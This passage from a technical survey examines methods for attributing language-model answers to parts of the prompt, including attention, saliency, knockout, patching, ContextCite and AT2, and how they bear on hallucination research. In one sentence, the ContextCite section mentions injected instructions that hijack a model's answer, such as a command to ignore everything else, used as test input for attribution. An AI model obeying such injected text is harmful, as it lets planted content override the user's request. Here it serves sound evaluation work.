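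Hajji and colleagues compared rollout with simpler ways of combining attention heads in a hallucination detector, across six models. Replacing an average over heads with rollout changed the AUROC by less than 0.002 for every model. This gives little reason to prefer rollout for hallucination detection, although the detector also uses the probability of each word, which may have masked differences between the attention measures.

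### Saliency scores

The saliency score relates attention to a particular output, whereas attention weights, norms and rollout only describe how information moves through the model. The score estimates how much a loss $\mathcal L$, which measures how badly the model predicts a chosen target, would change if a given attention weight were removed.

The derivation takes one step. For a small change $\delta$ in the weight $A_{ij}$, calculus gives

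$$\mathcal L(A_{ij}+\delta)\approx\mathcal L(A_{ij})+\delta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Removing the weight means setting $\delta=-A_{ij}$, so the loss changes by about $-A_{ij}\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial A_{ij}$. The saliency score is the size of this change:

$$I_{ij}=\left|A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{ij}}\right|$$

If an attention weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −3, removing it would raise the loss by about 0.6. An attention sink with a weight of 0.40 and a gradient near zero gets a score near zero. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the weights, whereas removing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each.

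Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built on older saliency work in *Label Words are Anchors*, using this score to measure how information flows between tokens. They gave GPT2-XL a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", and asked it to label a new text. They averaged the scores over three groups of token pairs: from the example texts to their labels, from the labels to the last token, and all other pairs. In early layers, information flowed strongly from texts to labels and weakly from labels to the last token. In deep layers, the flow from labels to the last token dominated.

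They tested the first part of this account by blocking attention from the label words to the text before them. This changed the model's output considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Blocking random words instead also had little effect. The saliency scores had therefore identified a route that the model used, at least in this task. The same test can't be applied to questions with a reference text, because they have no labels that repeat in fixed places.

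Papers differ in how they combine attention heads. Wang, Li and colleagues add up $A_{ij}\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial A_{ij}$ over the heads in a layer and then take the absolute value. Wang, Ren and colleagues take the absolute value for each head and then add. If two heads contribute +0.3 and −0.2, the first method gives the net effect, 0.1, and the second gives 0.5. Wang, Li and colleagues tried both and report similar results. Wang, Ren and colleagues print the formula with a transposed attention matrix, which makes sense only if the gradients are transposed as well.

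Because the score uses an absolute value, it does not distinguish weights that support the target from weights that oppose it. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that in the final layers, attention from the end of the prompt to the key fell while the saliency of this route stayed high. They interpret this as competition between the passage and parametric knowledge, the last of their four proposed stages. But a high score shows only that the loss is sensitive to these weights, and they would need at least the sign of the effect to support the claim of competition.

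The estimate can also fail because it is accurate only for small changes, and removing a weight may be a large change. If a passage gives the highway number twice, either mention may be enough for the model to answer. Removing just one would then change little, so both may have low scores even though the answer depends on the passage.

### The loss determines the question

A saliency score has no meaning until the loss is specified. For the Kentucky highway, at the position just before the number, there are at least three reasonable choices:

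- With $-\log p(60)$, the score measures which weights affect the probability of the correct number.
- With $-\log p(70)$, it measures which weights affect the probability of the fabricated number.
- With $\log p(70)-\log p(60)$, it measures which weights affect the choice between the two.

A weight on the word "highway" may make every highway number more likely, in which case it would score highly under the first two losses and near zero under the third. Researchers who want to know why a model fabricated this particular number need the third loss. It is also safer than a loss averaged over the whole answer, which counts "U.S." and "Highway" as much as the number even though the question already supplies both words.

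The first two losses also complicate comparisons between correct and fabricated answers. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, the gradient with respect to the score the model gives the target word is $p-1$. This is −0.01 when the model assigns the word a probability of 0.99, and −0.5 when it assigns 0.5. All else being equal, saliency scores in the second case are 50 times as large. A fabricated answer could therefore appear to depend more on every part of the prompt just because the model assigned it a lower probability. Dividing each segment's score by the sum over all segments removes this difference in scale.

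### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output predates current language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and apply a single layer of attention at the end.

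For the first test, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The average τ was about 0.37 for film reviews, 0.20 for questions about news articles, and around 0.1 for sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. Overall, rankings based on deleting one word at a time agreed with attention no better than the gradient rankings did. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

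For the second test, they shuffled the attention weights or searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model's attention focused on the word "waste", but they could move it to "was" and get the same prediction. They concluded that a heat map of attention weights can mislead readers about why a model made its prediction. In some cases, changing the attention did change the output, as when a model diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes that contained a few words strongly indicating the disease.

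Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but disputed the second. A model learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, but the substituted weights did not come from a trained model. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many combinations of weights give the same result.

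Their own experiments showed that some of the tasks were poor tests. They trained models that had to give every word equal weight and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, with those of models that learned the weights. On one set of news articles, the score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. If a task doesn't need attention, changing the weights can't reveal much about whether attention explains anything.

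They then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On a second medical task, about types of anaemia, the imitating model's weights worked as well as the original ones.

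The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth, that irrelevant words may have lowered the correlations, and that a prediction can have several valid explanations. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested another requirement, whether showing people attention maps increases their trust in and reliance on a model. They concluded that it does not, even in tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon.

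The most useful part of the dispute for language models is Jain and Wallace's suggested explanation for the low correlations. In a recurrent network, the state at "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone. Hidden states in a language model also contain information from other positions, so a segment's attention total shows which positions the model reads from but not where the information there came from.

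Attention weights may still track the output closely in some settings. In the labelling task of Wang, Li and colleagues, the last token's attention weights on the label words in deep layers predicted the model's choice of label with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. This is a correlation, and we can't know whether it holds for another task without testing it there.

### Testing the measures where the source is known

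Much of the dispute rested on comparisons between imperfect measures. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead built prompts in which they knew where the answer came from. They hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and asked for the password. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they calculated the "hit ratio", the share of the total importance score that a method assigned to the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question.

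They also proposed Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), which adds an adjustable number, or bias, to each input token's raw attention scores before the model converts them into weights. Each token has one bias, which applies in every layer and head. An optimiser then searches for the biases that make the target word most likely, with a penalty for using large biases on many tokens. Each token's resulting bias is its importance score.

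The table gives some of the results for LLaMA-2 7B. AT2 is the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, and input × gradient is calculated like the saliency score but uses the input vectors instead of the attention weights. The last two columns, calculated from the published hit ratios, give the average score of a relevant token divided by the average score of an irrelevant one.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant vs irrelevant token, 1,000 | Relevant vs irrelevant token, 4,000 |
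|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Input × gradient | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse on long prompts. The last two columns support this for input × gradient, which did no better than equal scores at 4,000 tokens, but not for AT2. AT2's hit ratio fell because the longer prompt contained four times as much text, and small scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up to a large total. On average, relevant tokens stood out as clearly as before. This is the same difference between totals and averages as in the worked example, so a low hit ratio does not imply a poor ranking of tokens.

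Even so, ABO gave more than half of its total score to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens. The existing methods often mistakenly gave high scores to sentence boundaries and frequent words such as "the" and "of", which is a reason to inspect the highest-scoring tokens before interpreting a segment total. The hit ratio is also lenient in that a method would get a perfect result by assigning everything to the question and nothing to the hidden sentence.

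A second test uses only the ranking of the tokens, so it is less sensitive to small scores. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked tokens from long prompts and checked whether Qwen3-14B could still answer questions about the prompts. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 81.7% for ABO, 81.2% for AT2 and 79.3% for input × gradient. With 95% deleted, it was 51.2%, 36.2% and 9.8%, respectively. The methods thus performed similarly at finding tokens the model could do without, and differed mainly in identifying the few it needed most.

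ABO needs a separate optimisation for every example, and its results vary between runs. The test of hit ratios covers only questions whose answer the model can copy from the prompt. A high bias shows that more attention to a token would make the target word more likely. This could be true of a token the model had ignored, so ABO does not quite measure attribution, despite being called an attribution method.

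An experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the difference. They chose 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong, apparently because it misread or overlooked a key word such as "remaining", and manually increased the attention to that word. The model then solved 45 of them. The word could therefore change the answer, even though by their account it had too little influence on the original one.

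## Testing influence by blocking or replacing a part

Attention weights and saliency scores estimate influence without changing anything in the model. A more direct test is to remove or replace part of the prompt text, the attention between tokens, or the hidden states, then run the model again and see how much the result changes.

### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in 2023. They took the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. As an algorithm, it looks like this:

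1. Choose the source tokens, the receiving tokens and the layers.
2. Run the model on the prompt and the answer without any changes, and record the outcome.
3. Run it again on exactly the same text. In the chosen layers, stop every attention head at the receiving tokens from attending to the source tokens.
4. Compare the two outcomes.

The second run has to use the same answer as the first. If the model writes a new answer, one changed word alters the input for every later word, and the comparison mixes this effect with the effect of blocking. Geva and colleagues avoided the problem by examining only the next token, which was sometimes only the start of the answer, such as "Wash" for Washington.

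Anyone who implements the method from Geva and colleagues' formula should check the indices. The paper uses "source" for the token that attends, the opposite of its meaning here. The formula also requires that token to come before the one it attends to, although the causal mask already stops tokens from attending to later ones.

Studies of hallucination have kept the procedure but changed nearly every setting.

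| Study | Source tokens | Receiving tokens | Layers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | The subject, or all other words | Last token | A window of 9 layers (GPT-2) or 5 (GPT-J) | Probability of the next token |
| Duan and colleagues | The whole question | Last token of a supplied answer | Layer 20 and above, then six other starting layers | Distance between final hidden states |
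| *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* | Exact question tokens | All later tokens | From the first layer to the probe's layer | A probe's verdict on the answer |

### Masking a score or zeroing a weight

An attention head first computes a raw score for each token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers can block a token before or after this step, and the results differ.

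Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens. Their value vectors, simplified to single numbers, are 2, −1 and 4. The head's output is

$$0.5\times2+0.3\times(-1)+0.2\times4=1.5$$

Setting the second weight to zero after softmax gives

$$0.5\times2+0.2\times4=1.8$$

Setting the second score to minus infinity before softmax also makes the weight zero, but softmax then rescales the other two weights so that they add up to 1:

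$$\frac{0.5}{0.7}\times2+\frac{0.2}{0.7}\times4\approx2.57$$

Zeroing the weight removes only the token's contribution of −0.3. Masking the score also enlarges the other contributions, which accounts for over 70% of the increase from 1.5 to 2.57.

The more attention the blocked tokens had, the larger the rescaling. This adds to the effect of answer length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the question and the answer, masking 20 question tokens multiplies the weights on a three-token answer by 7.7 and those on a fifteen-token answer by 2.3.

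Masking keeps the sum of the head's weights at 1, as in normal operation, and comes closer to showing what the head would do if the tokens were absent. Zeroing isolates what the tokens contributed, but leaves the head's weights summing to less than 1.

Geva and colleagues mask scores. So do Duan and colleagues, who set them to −65,504, the lowest number in the 16-bit format that many models use. They call the matrix they change the "attention weight matrix", but such a large negative number makes sense only for scores. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* describes the operation as setting attention weights to zero, which, taken literally, would give 1.8 in the example. Geva and colleagues mention a third option, setting the value vectors to zero, and say it has the same blocking effect as their own method. It does block the same information, but the output in the example would be 1.8, compared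 with 2.57 for masking. Researchers should therefore state which operation their code performs.

### Direct and indirect routes

Like information from the passage, information from the question can take a direct or an indirect route to the last token of an answer:

- **Direct:** question → last token
- **Indirect:** question → earlier answer tokens → last token

Blocking the last token's attention to the question removes only the direct path between them. In the answer "U.S. Highway 60", the tokens before "60" already contain information about the question, and the last token can still get it by attending to them. Fixed wording such as "Answer:" can carry question content in the same way. A small effect may therefore mean that the answer did not depend on the question, or that the model had already copied the relevant information into other tokens.

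Geva and colleagues found clear evidence of such copying within the subject's name. They blocked the prompt's last token from accessing all but one of the subject tokens. The prediction usually remained when the accessible token was the last in the name, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100% when it was an earlier one. The name's last token had evidently collected what the model needed from the rest of the name.

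To close both routes, researchers have to block every later token from attending to the source tokens, starting at the first layer, as *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* does. The later hidden states then contain no information from the source tokens except what can be inferred from the written answer. For example, the answer "Columbia, the capital of South Carolina" repeats most of the question, so a model can recover the question from it even after a complete block.

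Information can also get around a block through the layers left unblocked. If blocking starts at layer 20, the last token's hidden state may already contain question content from earlier layers. Geva and colleagues call this information leakage. They block several adjacent layers at once to reduce it, but information can still pass through the layers before and after them.

Blocking a window of layers and blocking upward also test different things. Geva and colleagues moved a window of constant size through the model, covering just under a fifth of the layers in both GPT-2 and GPT-J, so the position where the probability falls most shows where the transfer matters. Duan and colleagues instead block every layer from a starting point to the top. In a 32-layer model, this removes access in 32 layers when blocking starts at layer 0, 12 at layer 20 and two at layer 30. Their curves therefore reflect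 both the position and the number of blocked layers.

Suppose blocking from layer 10 upward has an effect of 10, and blocking from layer 20 upward has an effect of 6. The difference of 4 is the effect that blocking layers 10 to 19 adds when the layers above them are already blocked. But blocking only layers 10 to 19 might have almost no effect, because the last token could collect the same information in layer 20 or above.

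### What to compare before and after

The distance between hidden states is the most general outcome. Duan and colleagues calculate

$$e=\lVert s-s^{B}\rVert_2$$

where $s$ is the final hidden state in the normal run and $s^B$ is the state after blocking. The distance can reveal a change that is too small to alter the model's choice of words, and it doesn't require a list of correct answers. But it shows only how far the state moved. One movement may reverse the choice between "60" and "70", while another of the same length hardly affects any word's probability. And at the end of a finished answer, the final hidden state predicts the text that follows, so a change there doesn't show that the model would have written a different answer.

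A drop in the answer's probability is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model became less likely to write that answer. It doesn't show what the model would write instead. Jensen-Shannon divergence covers all possible next words by comparing the probability distributions $P$ (before) and $Q$ (after) with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\ln\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

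It is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for distributions with no words in common. It measures the size of a change but not its direction, as two possible results of blocking the Kentucky passage show.

| | "60" | "70" | Another word | $\ln\,p(60)/p(70)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before blocking | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| After blocking, result A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
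| After blocking, result B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

In both cases, the probability of "60" falls by two thirds and the divergence is 0.105. But in result A the model is now more likely to produce the fabricated number than "60", while in result B it may just be starting a differently worded answer. The last column distinguishes the two cases by giving the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this logit difference over probability, partly because a probability already close to zero has little room to fall, so it can miss components that work against the correct answer.

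If blocking some tokens changes a probe's classification of an answer from true to false, the information the probe uses inside the model depended on those tokens, but the model might still write the same answer. Whether the classification changes also depends on how close the probe's probability was to its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the classification, while a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.55 does not. Reporting the change in probability as well avoids this problem.

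### Patching hidden states

Patching replaces a hidden state, or the output of some component, with the corresponding one from another run. Zhang and Nanda describe it with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model completes "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one state with its saved counterpart from the clean run.

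If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted state was enough to produce that answer. With $LD$ for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the normalised effect is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is $6/8=0.75$, meaning the patch restored three quarters of the preference for Paris that the corruption removed.

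Meng and colleagues used causal tracing in 2022 to locate factual knowledge in GPT models. The method creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so it doesn't need a second prompt, and then restores states from the clean run. Geva and colleagues distinguish causal tracing, which tests where information is located, from their own method, attention knockout, which tests where information moves.

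The direction of the replacement matters too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "denoising" for inserting a clean state into a corrupted run and "noising" for inserting a corrupted state into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary.

Noising (corrupting one part of an intact prompt) and denoising (restoring one part of a corrupted prompt) can give opposite results. Suppose an answer requires both the road's name from the question and the highway number from the passage. Noising identifies both parts, because corrupting either one breaks the answer. Denoising identifies neither, because restoring only one after both are corrupted doesn't bring the answer back. If the number instead appears twice in the passage and either mention is enough, noising identifies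 neither mention and denoising identifies both, because one intact mention is sufficient.

A patch traces the information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces the language. In the Kentucky item, changing only "60" to "70" in the passage traces the number. Replacing the whole passage would also change the topic, wording and length, so it would be unclear which change caused any effect.

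A more precise variant, path patching, lets the replaced state affect only one chosen component. This separates direct from indirect routes of influence, which ordinary patching cannot do because a replaced state affects everything computed from it.

Researchers can also patch the input tokens. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* replaces the exact tokens in questions the model answered correctly with those from another question, then checks whether a probe's prediction about the original answer changes. If "South Carolina" becomes "Ohio", the answer "Columbia" becomes false, so a reliable probe's prediction should change. There is no such expected result for blocking, because it removes the question without making the answer false.

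### Deleting sentences from the prompt

Researchers can delete or replace text in a prompt without access to the model's weights or hidden states. They do need the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer, which not every commercial service provides. If it isn't available, they have to estimate it by generating many answers and counting how often each one occurs.

The simplest version deletes one sentence at a time, which takes an additional run for every sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random sets of sentences instead. They keep each sentence with a probability of one half, calculate the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer, and repeat this for different sets. They then fit a linear model:

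$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side converts the probability from a number between 0 and 1 into a number of any size, which suits a linear model better.

Suppose the converted value is 3 with both sentences of the Kentucky passage, −1 without the first and 2 without the second. The first sentence then has a score of 4 and the second a score of 1. If the effects add up, deleting both sentences should give −2. These values correspond to answer probabilities of 95% with the full passage, 27% without the first sentence and 12% without either.

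ContextCite uses a fitting method called LASSO, which sets the scores of unimportant sentences to zero. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method needs few runs of the model. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs, each with a random set of sentences deleted, were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They measured the drop in the answer's log-probability after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With 32 deletions, ContextCite consistently matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity in meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. Average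 attention came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi.

The ContextCite paper also tested cases in which the influential text was known, by inserting instructions that hijack the model's answer, such as a command to ignore everything else. ContextCite ranked the inserted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the method finds a single dominant cause, but most answers depend on less conspicuous text.

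A high ContextCite score identifies text that led to an answer, even if the text doesn't support the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and so fabricates an answer, the misread sentence should score high, while a search for supporting evidence may find nothing. If the answer comes from parametric knowledge, all the scores should be low.

The method can also miss indirect influence. To attribute one statement in a longer answer, it deletes sentences from the context but keeps the preceding part of the answer. If the model has already written "U.S. Highway 60" in its first sentence, it can copy the number into its third sentence even after the source passage is deleted. The scores for the third sentence would then be low, although the number originally came from that passage.

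### Predicting the effect of a deletion

ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* reduces this cost with AT2, which learns from past deletions how far to trust each attention head. The score of source $i$ is

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,T_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $T_{\ell h}(i)$ is the average attention from the answer tokens to the whole source in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient. The coefficients depend on the model but not on the example. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, or about 64,000 runs. Instead of deleting text, AT2 masks attention to it in every layer and head, which keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions.

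Once trained, AT2 calculates the scores for a new answer in less than half the time of one run. After about 2,000 answers, its total computation, including training, falls below that of a method that needs 32 runs per answer.

The tests used 400 examples from each dataset and covered Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model whose final answers AT2 traced to its intermediate reasoning. AT2 consistently outperformed gradients and average attention, and did about as well as fitting a separate linear model for each answer to the effects of many deletions. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task under test. Attention can thus predict the effect of removing text even when a plain average over the heads cannot.

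These results measure how well AT2 predicts the effects of masking, so they share any weakness masking has as a measure of influence. According to the paper, attention weights also miss interactions between sources and relate to all the likely next words, not only the one the model picks. If a model gives "60" a probability of 0.5 and "70" a probability of 0.4, its attention may reflect evidence for both, so AT2 could give a high score to text that supports the number the model did not write.

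*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions of an image, but takes its attention data only from samples with correct final answers. Hallucination researchers should include fabricated answers in the training data, because the attention heads that best predict influence may differ between correct and fabricated answers.

### How an intervention can mislead

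An intervention can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, to replacing it with another subject of the same token length. The effect of restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across different window sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

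Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason in a simpler task, where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One attention head normally helps by detecting that John's name occurs twice. Under noise, the head largely lost its usual attention pattern, and patching made it look harmful. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement produced the sharper peaks. They still recommend replacement because it gives the model an ordinary prompt.

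Attention knockout may have a similar problem, since masking a heavily attended segment can make the remaining attention weights several times larger. A probe trained on normal hidden states could then give a different output because the states differ from its training data, not because they have lost information about the answer.

Later layers can also compensate for a removed component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which normally contribute little but take over when a researcher disables another head. They cite McGrath and colleagues, who found that the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. If a head normally raises the correct word's logit by 10, removing it would lower the logit by only about 3. An intervention can also fail to block a component completely. Choe and colleagues found that an earlier technique did not sufficiently suppress the influence of attention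 on factual recall, so they blocked the output of each module directly.

Redundant information hides influence even if the model doesn't compensate. Suppose the passage gives the highway number twice, and the converted probability of "60" in ContextCite's formula is as follows.

| Mentions left in the passage | Converted probability of "60" |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| Only the first | 3 |
| Only the second | 3 |
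| Neither | −2 |

Deleting one mention at a time gives each a score of zero. Random deletions do better because they sometimes remove both. An ordinary linear fit to the four combinations of keeping or deleting each mention gives each a score of 2.5. The fit still predicts −0.75 when both are missing, well above the true value of −2, because a linear model cannot represent that either mention alone is enough. Researchers who suspect redundancy should delete the mentions together.

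The answer may also be in the model's parametric knowledge, so the model may still answer "60" after every mention is removed from the passage. If the number in the passage is instead replaced with "70" and the model changes its answer to "70", it must be reading the number from the passage. This shows that the model follows the passage when the two sources conflict, but not that it needed the passage for its original answer.

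### Controls

Blocking almost anything changes the output a little, so a test should compare the effect of blocking the chosen tokens with the effect of blocking tokens that should not matter. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* compares exact question tokens with randomly selected ones, for both blocking and replacement. The random tokens should come from the same segment as the tokens under test but not include them. Several random selections are better than one, because a single selection may include an important word by chance.

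Comparisons should also block the same number of tokens. Blocking a 100-token passage removes more of the model's input than blocking a 12-token question, so a larger effect would not show that the passage contains more important information. Matching the number of tokens is not always enough when the method masks scores, because the amount of rescaling depends on how much attention the blocked tokens had. A stricter control blocks random tokens whose total attention weight is similar to that of the tokens being tested.

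The first token needs to be treated separately because Geva and colleagues found that blocking it usually caused a substantial drop in probability, whatever the token was. When they left it unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words was less than 5% instead of about 20%. The two transfers still happened in the same order, but blocking the first token had caused much of the drop originally measured for each.

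Finally, the result should hold for layer windows of different sizes. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same general pattern, with larger drops for wider windows. The exception was GPT-2 with a single-layer window, where blocking the relation words, which show whether the prompt asks about, for example, a company's owner or its founder, had no significant effect. If they had tested only that setting, they could have concluded that the model did not need those words.

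## Blocking the question: correct answers change more than fabricated ones

Duan and colleagues used attention knockout to test whether correct and fabricated answers depend equally on the question. They ran 1,000 pairs of correct and fabricated answers from HaluEval through LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and LLaMA-2 13B. They then repeated the runs while stopping the answer's last token from attending to any question token from layer 20 upward. Counting layers from zero, this covers the last 12 of 32 layers in the 7B models and the last 20 of 40 in the 13B model. They measured the effect as the L2 (straight-line) distance between the final hidden states with and without the block.

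The distance was larger for correct answers in all three models. Duan and colleagues call the difference considerable and consistent, but they show it only in a plot, without averages or a significance test. They conclude that a model needs information directly from the question to produce a correct answer, but doesn't need much of it to produce a fabricated one. They also suggest that making a model draw more directly on the question could reduce hallucination.

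### What the result can show

Blocking the question could still have a large effect on fabricated answers, even though it has a larger one on correct answers. If it moved the hidden state by 100 units for correct answers and 70 for fabricated ones, both would depend heavily on the question. Duan and colleagues did not block irrelevant tokens as a control, so their result can't show whether the effect on fabricated answers is small. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, blocking randomly chosen question tokens changed a probe's output far less than blocking the exact question tokens. Duan and colleagues also blocked the whole question at once, so their result can't show whether the names in it mattered more than words such as "which".

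The experiment is weak evidence about how a model produces an answer, because Duan and colleagues measured the hidden state after the last word of a supplied answer. A model writing its own answer chooses the first word from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. That state is the same whether a correct or a fabricated answer follows, so blocking the question would move it by the same distance in both cases. The gap between the two kinds of answer therefore arises only once the model has started to read them. Testing how a model produces answers would require measuring how much blocking the question lowers the probability of the first word that differs between the correct and fabricated answers.

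Answer length could also explain the gap. Correct answers in HaluEval are usually much shorter than fabricated ones, and Duan and colleagues cut only the direct route from the question to the last token. If the answer is the single token "China", the last token has no earlier answer tokens from which to collect information about the question. An eleven-word answer has at least ten earlier tokens, which can all attend to the question in every layer, and some may repeat its words. So the same block can remove more information from a short answer than from a long one, whether or not the answer is true.

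The distance also depends on the norm of the hidden states. If the state has a norm of 100 after a short answer and 70 after a long one, a 10% change gives distances of 10 and 7. Dividing each distance by the norm of the unblocked state would correct for this, but Duan and colleagues use the raw distance.

The experiment also cannot rank the parts of the input, because Duan and colleagues blocked only the question. They do not state whether the input in this test included the reference text, which would have given the last token another source for many of the same facts. They did compare inputs with and without the reference text, but they used the awareness score, which is not on the same scale as these distances.

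### The S-shaped layer curve

Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment with blocks that started at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 and extended to the top layer. For each starting layer, they plotted the average effect for correct answers minus the average effect for fabricated ones. This gap shrinks as the start moves from layer 0 to layer 10, grows from 10 to 20, and shrinks again after 20. Duan and colleagues conclude from this S-shaped curve that the middle layers are better than the others at detecting hallucinations.

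The experiment's design partly explains the final decline. As the starting layer moves up, fewer layers are blocked, and the gap must reach zero when none are. At the last point on the curve, only two layers are still blocked in the 7B models. Ten are still blocked in the 13B model, so a decline by layer 30 is less of a given, but its gap must also reach zero at layer 40.

The table uses invented numbers for a 32-layer model to make the rest of the curve easier to interpret. They produce a curve of the same shape.

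| Blocking starts at | Layers blocked | Effect, correct | Effect, fabricated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 32 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Layer 10 | 22 | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Layer 20 | 12 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Layer 30 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| No blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The point at layer 20 comes from blocking layers 20 to 31, so blocking layers 10 to 19 can't explain the wide gap there. Extending the block to include layers 10 to 19 narrows the gap, because it increases the effect in the table by 20 for correct answers and by 30 for fabricated ones. If anything, direct access to the question in those layers mattered more for the fabricated answers. Adding layers 0 to 9 widens the gap, although Duan and colleagues conclude that these layers contribute little to the distinction between correct and fabricated answers.

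Even these differences don't isolate the contribution of each group of layers, because blocking from layer 20 upward may already remove most of what the last token of a correct answer gets from the question.

The gap grows between layers 10 and 20 while the number of blocked layers falls, so it can't depend only on that number. Blocking direct access in the upper layers is also enough to produce a gap, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the last token extracts facts from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers. The curve does not show where a probe would best detect a false answer, since a probe can read information that the blocked connection did not supply.

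A window of constant width avoids the built-in decline. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) moved such a window through three newer models and switched off the MLPs inside it. The log-probability of the target answer fell most at layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though the effect was more spread out in Qwen, and at layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. The Llama and Mistral models both have 32 layers, so the most important layers can differ even between models of the same depth.

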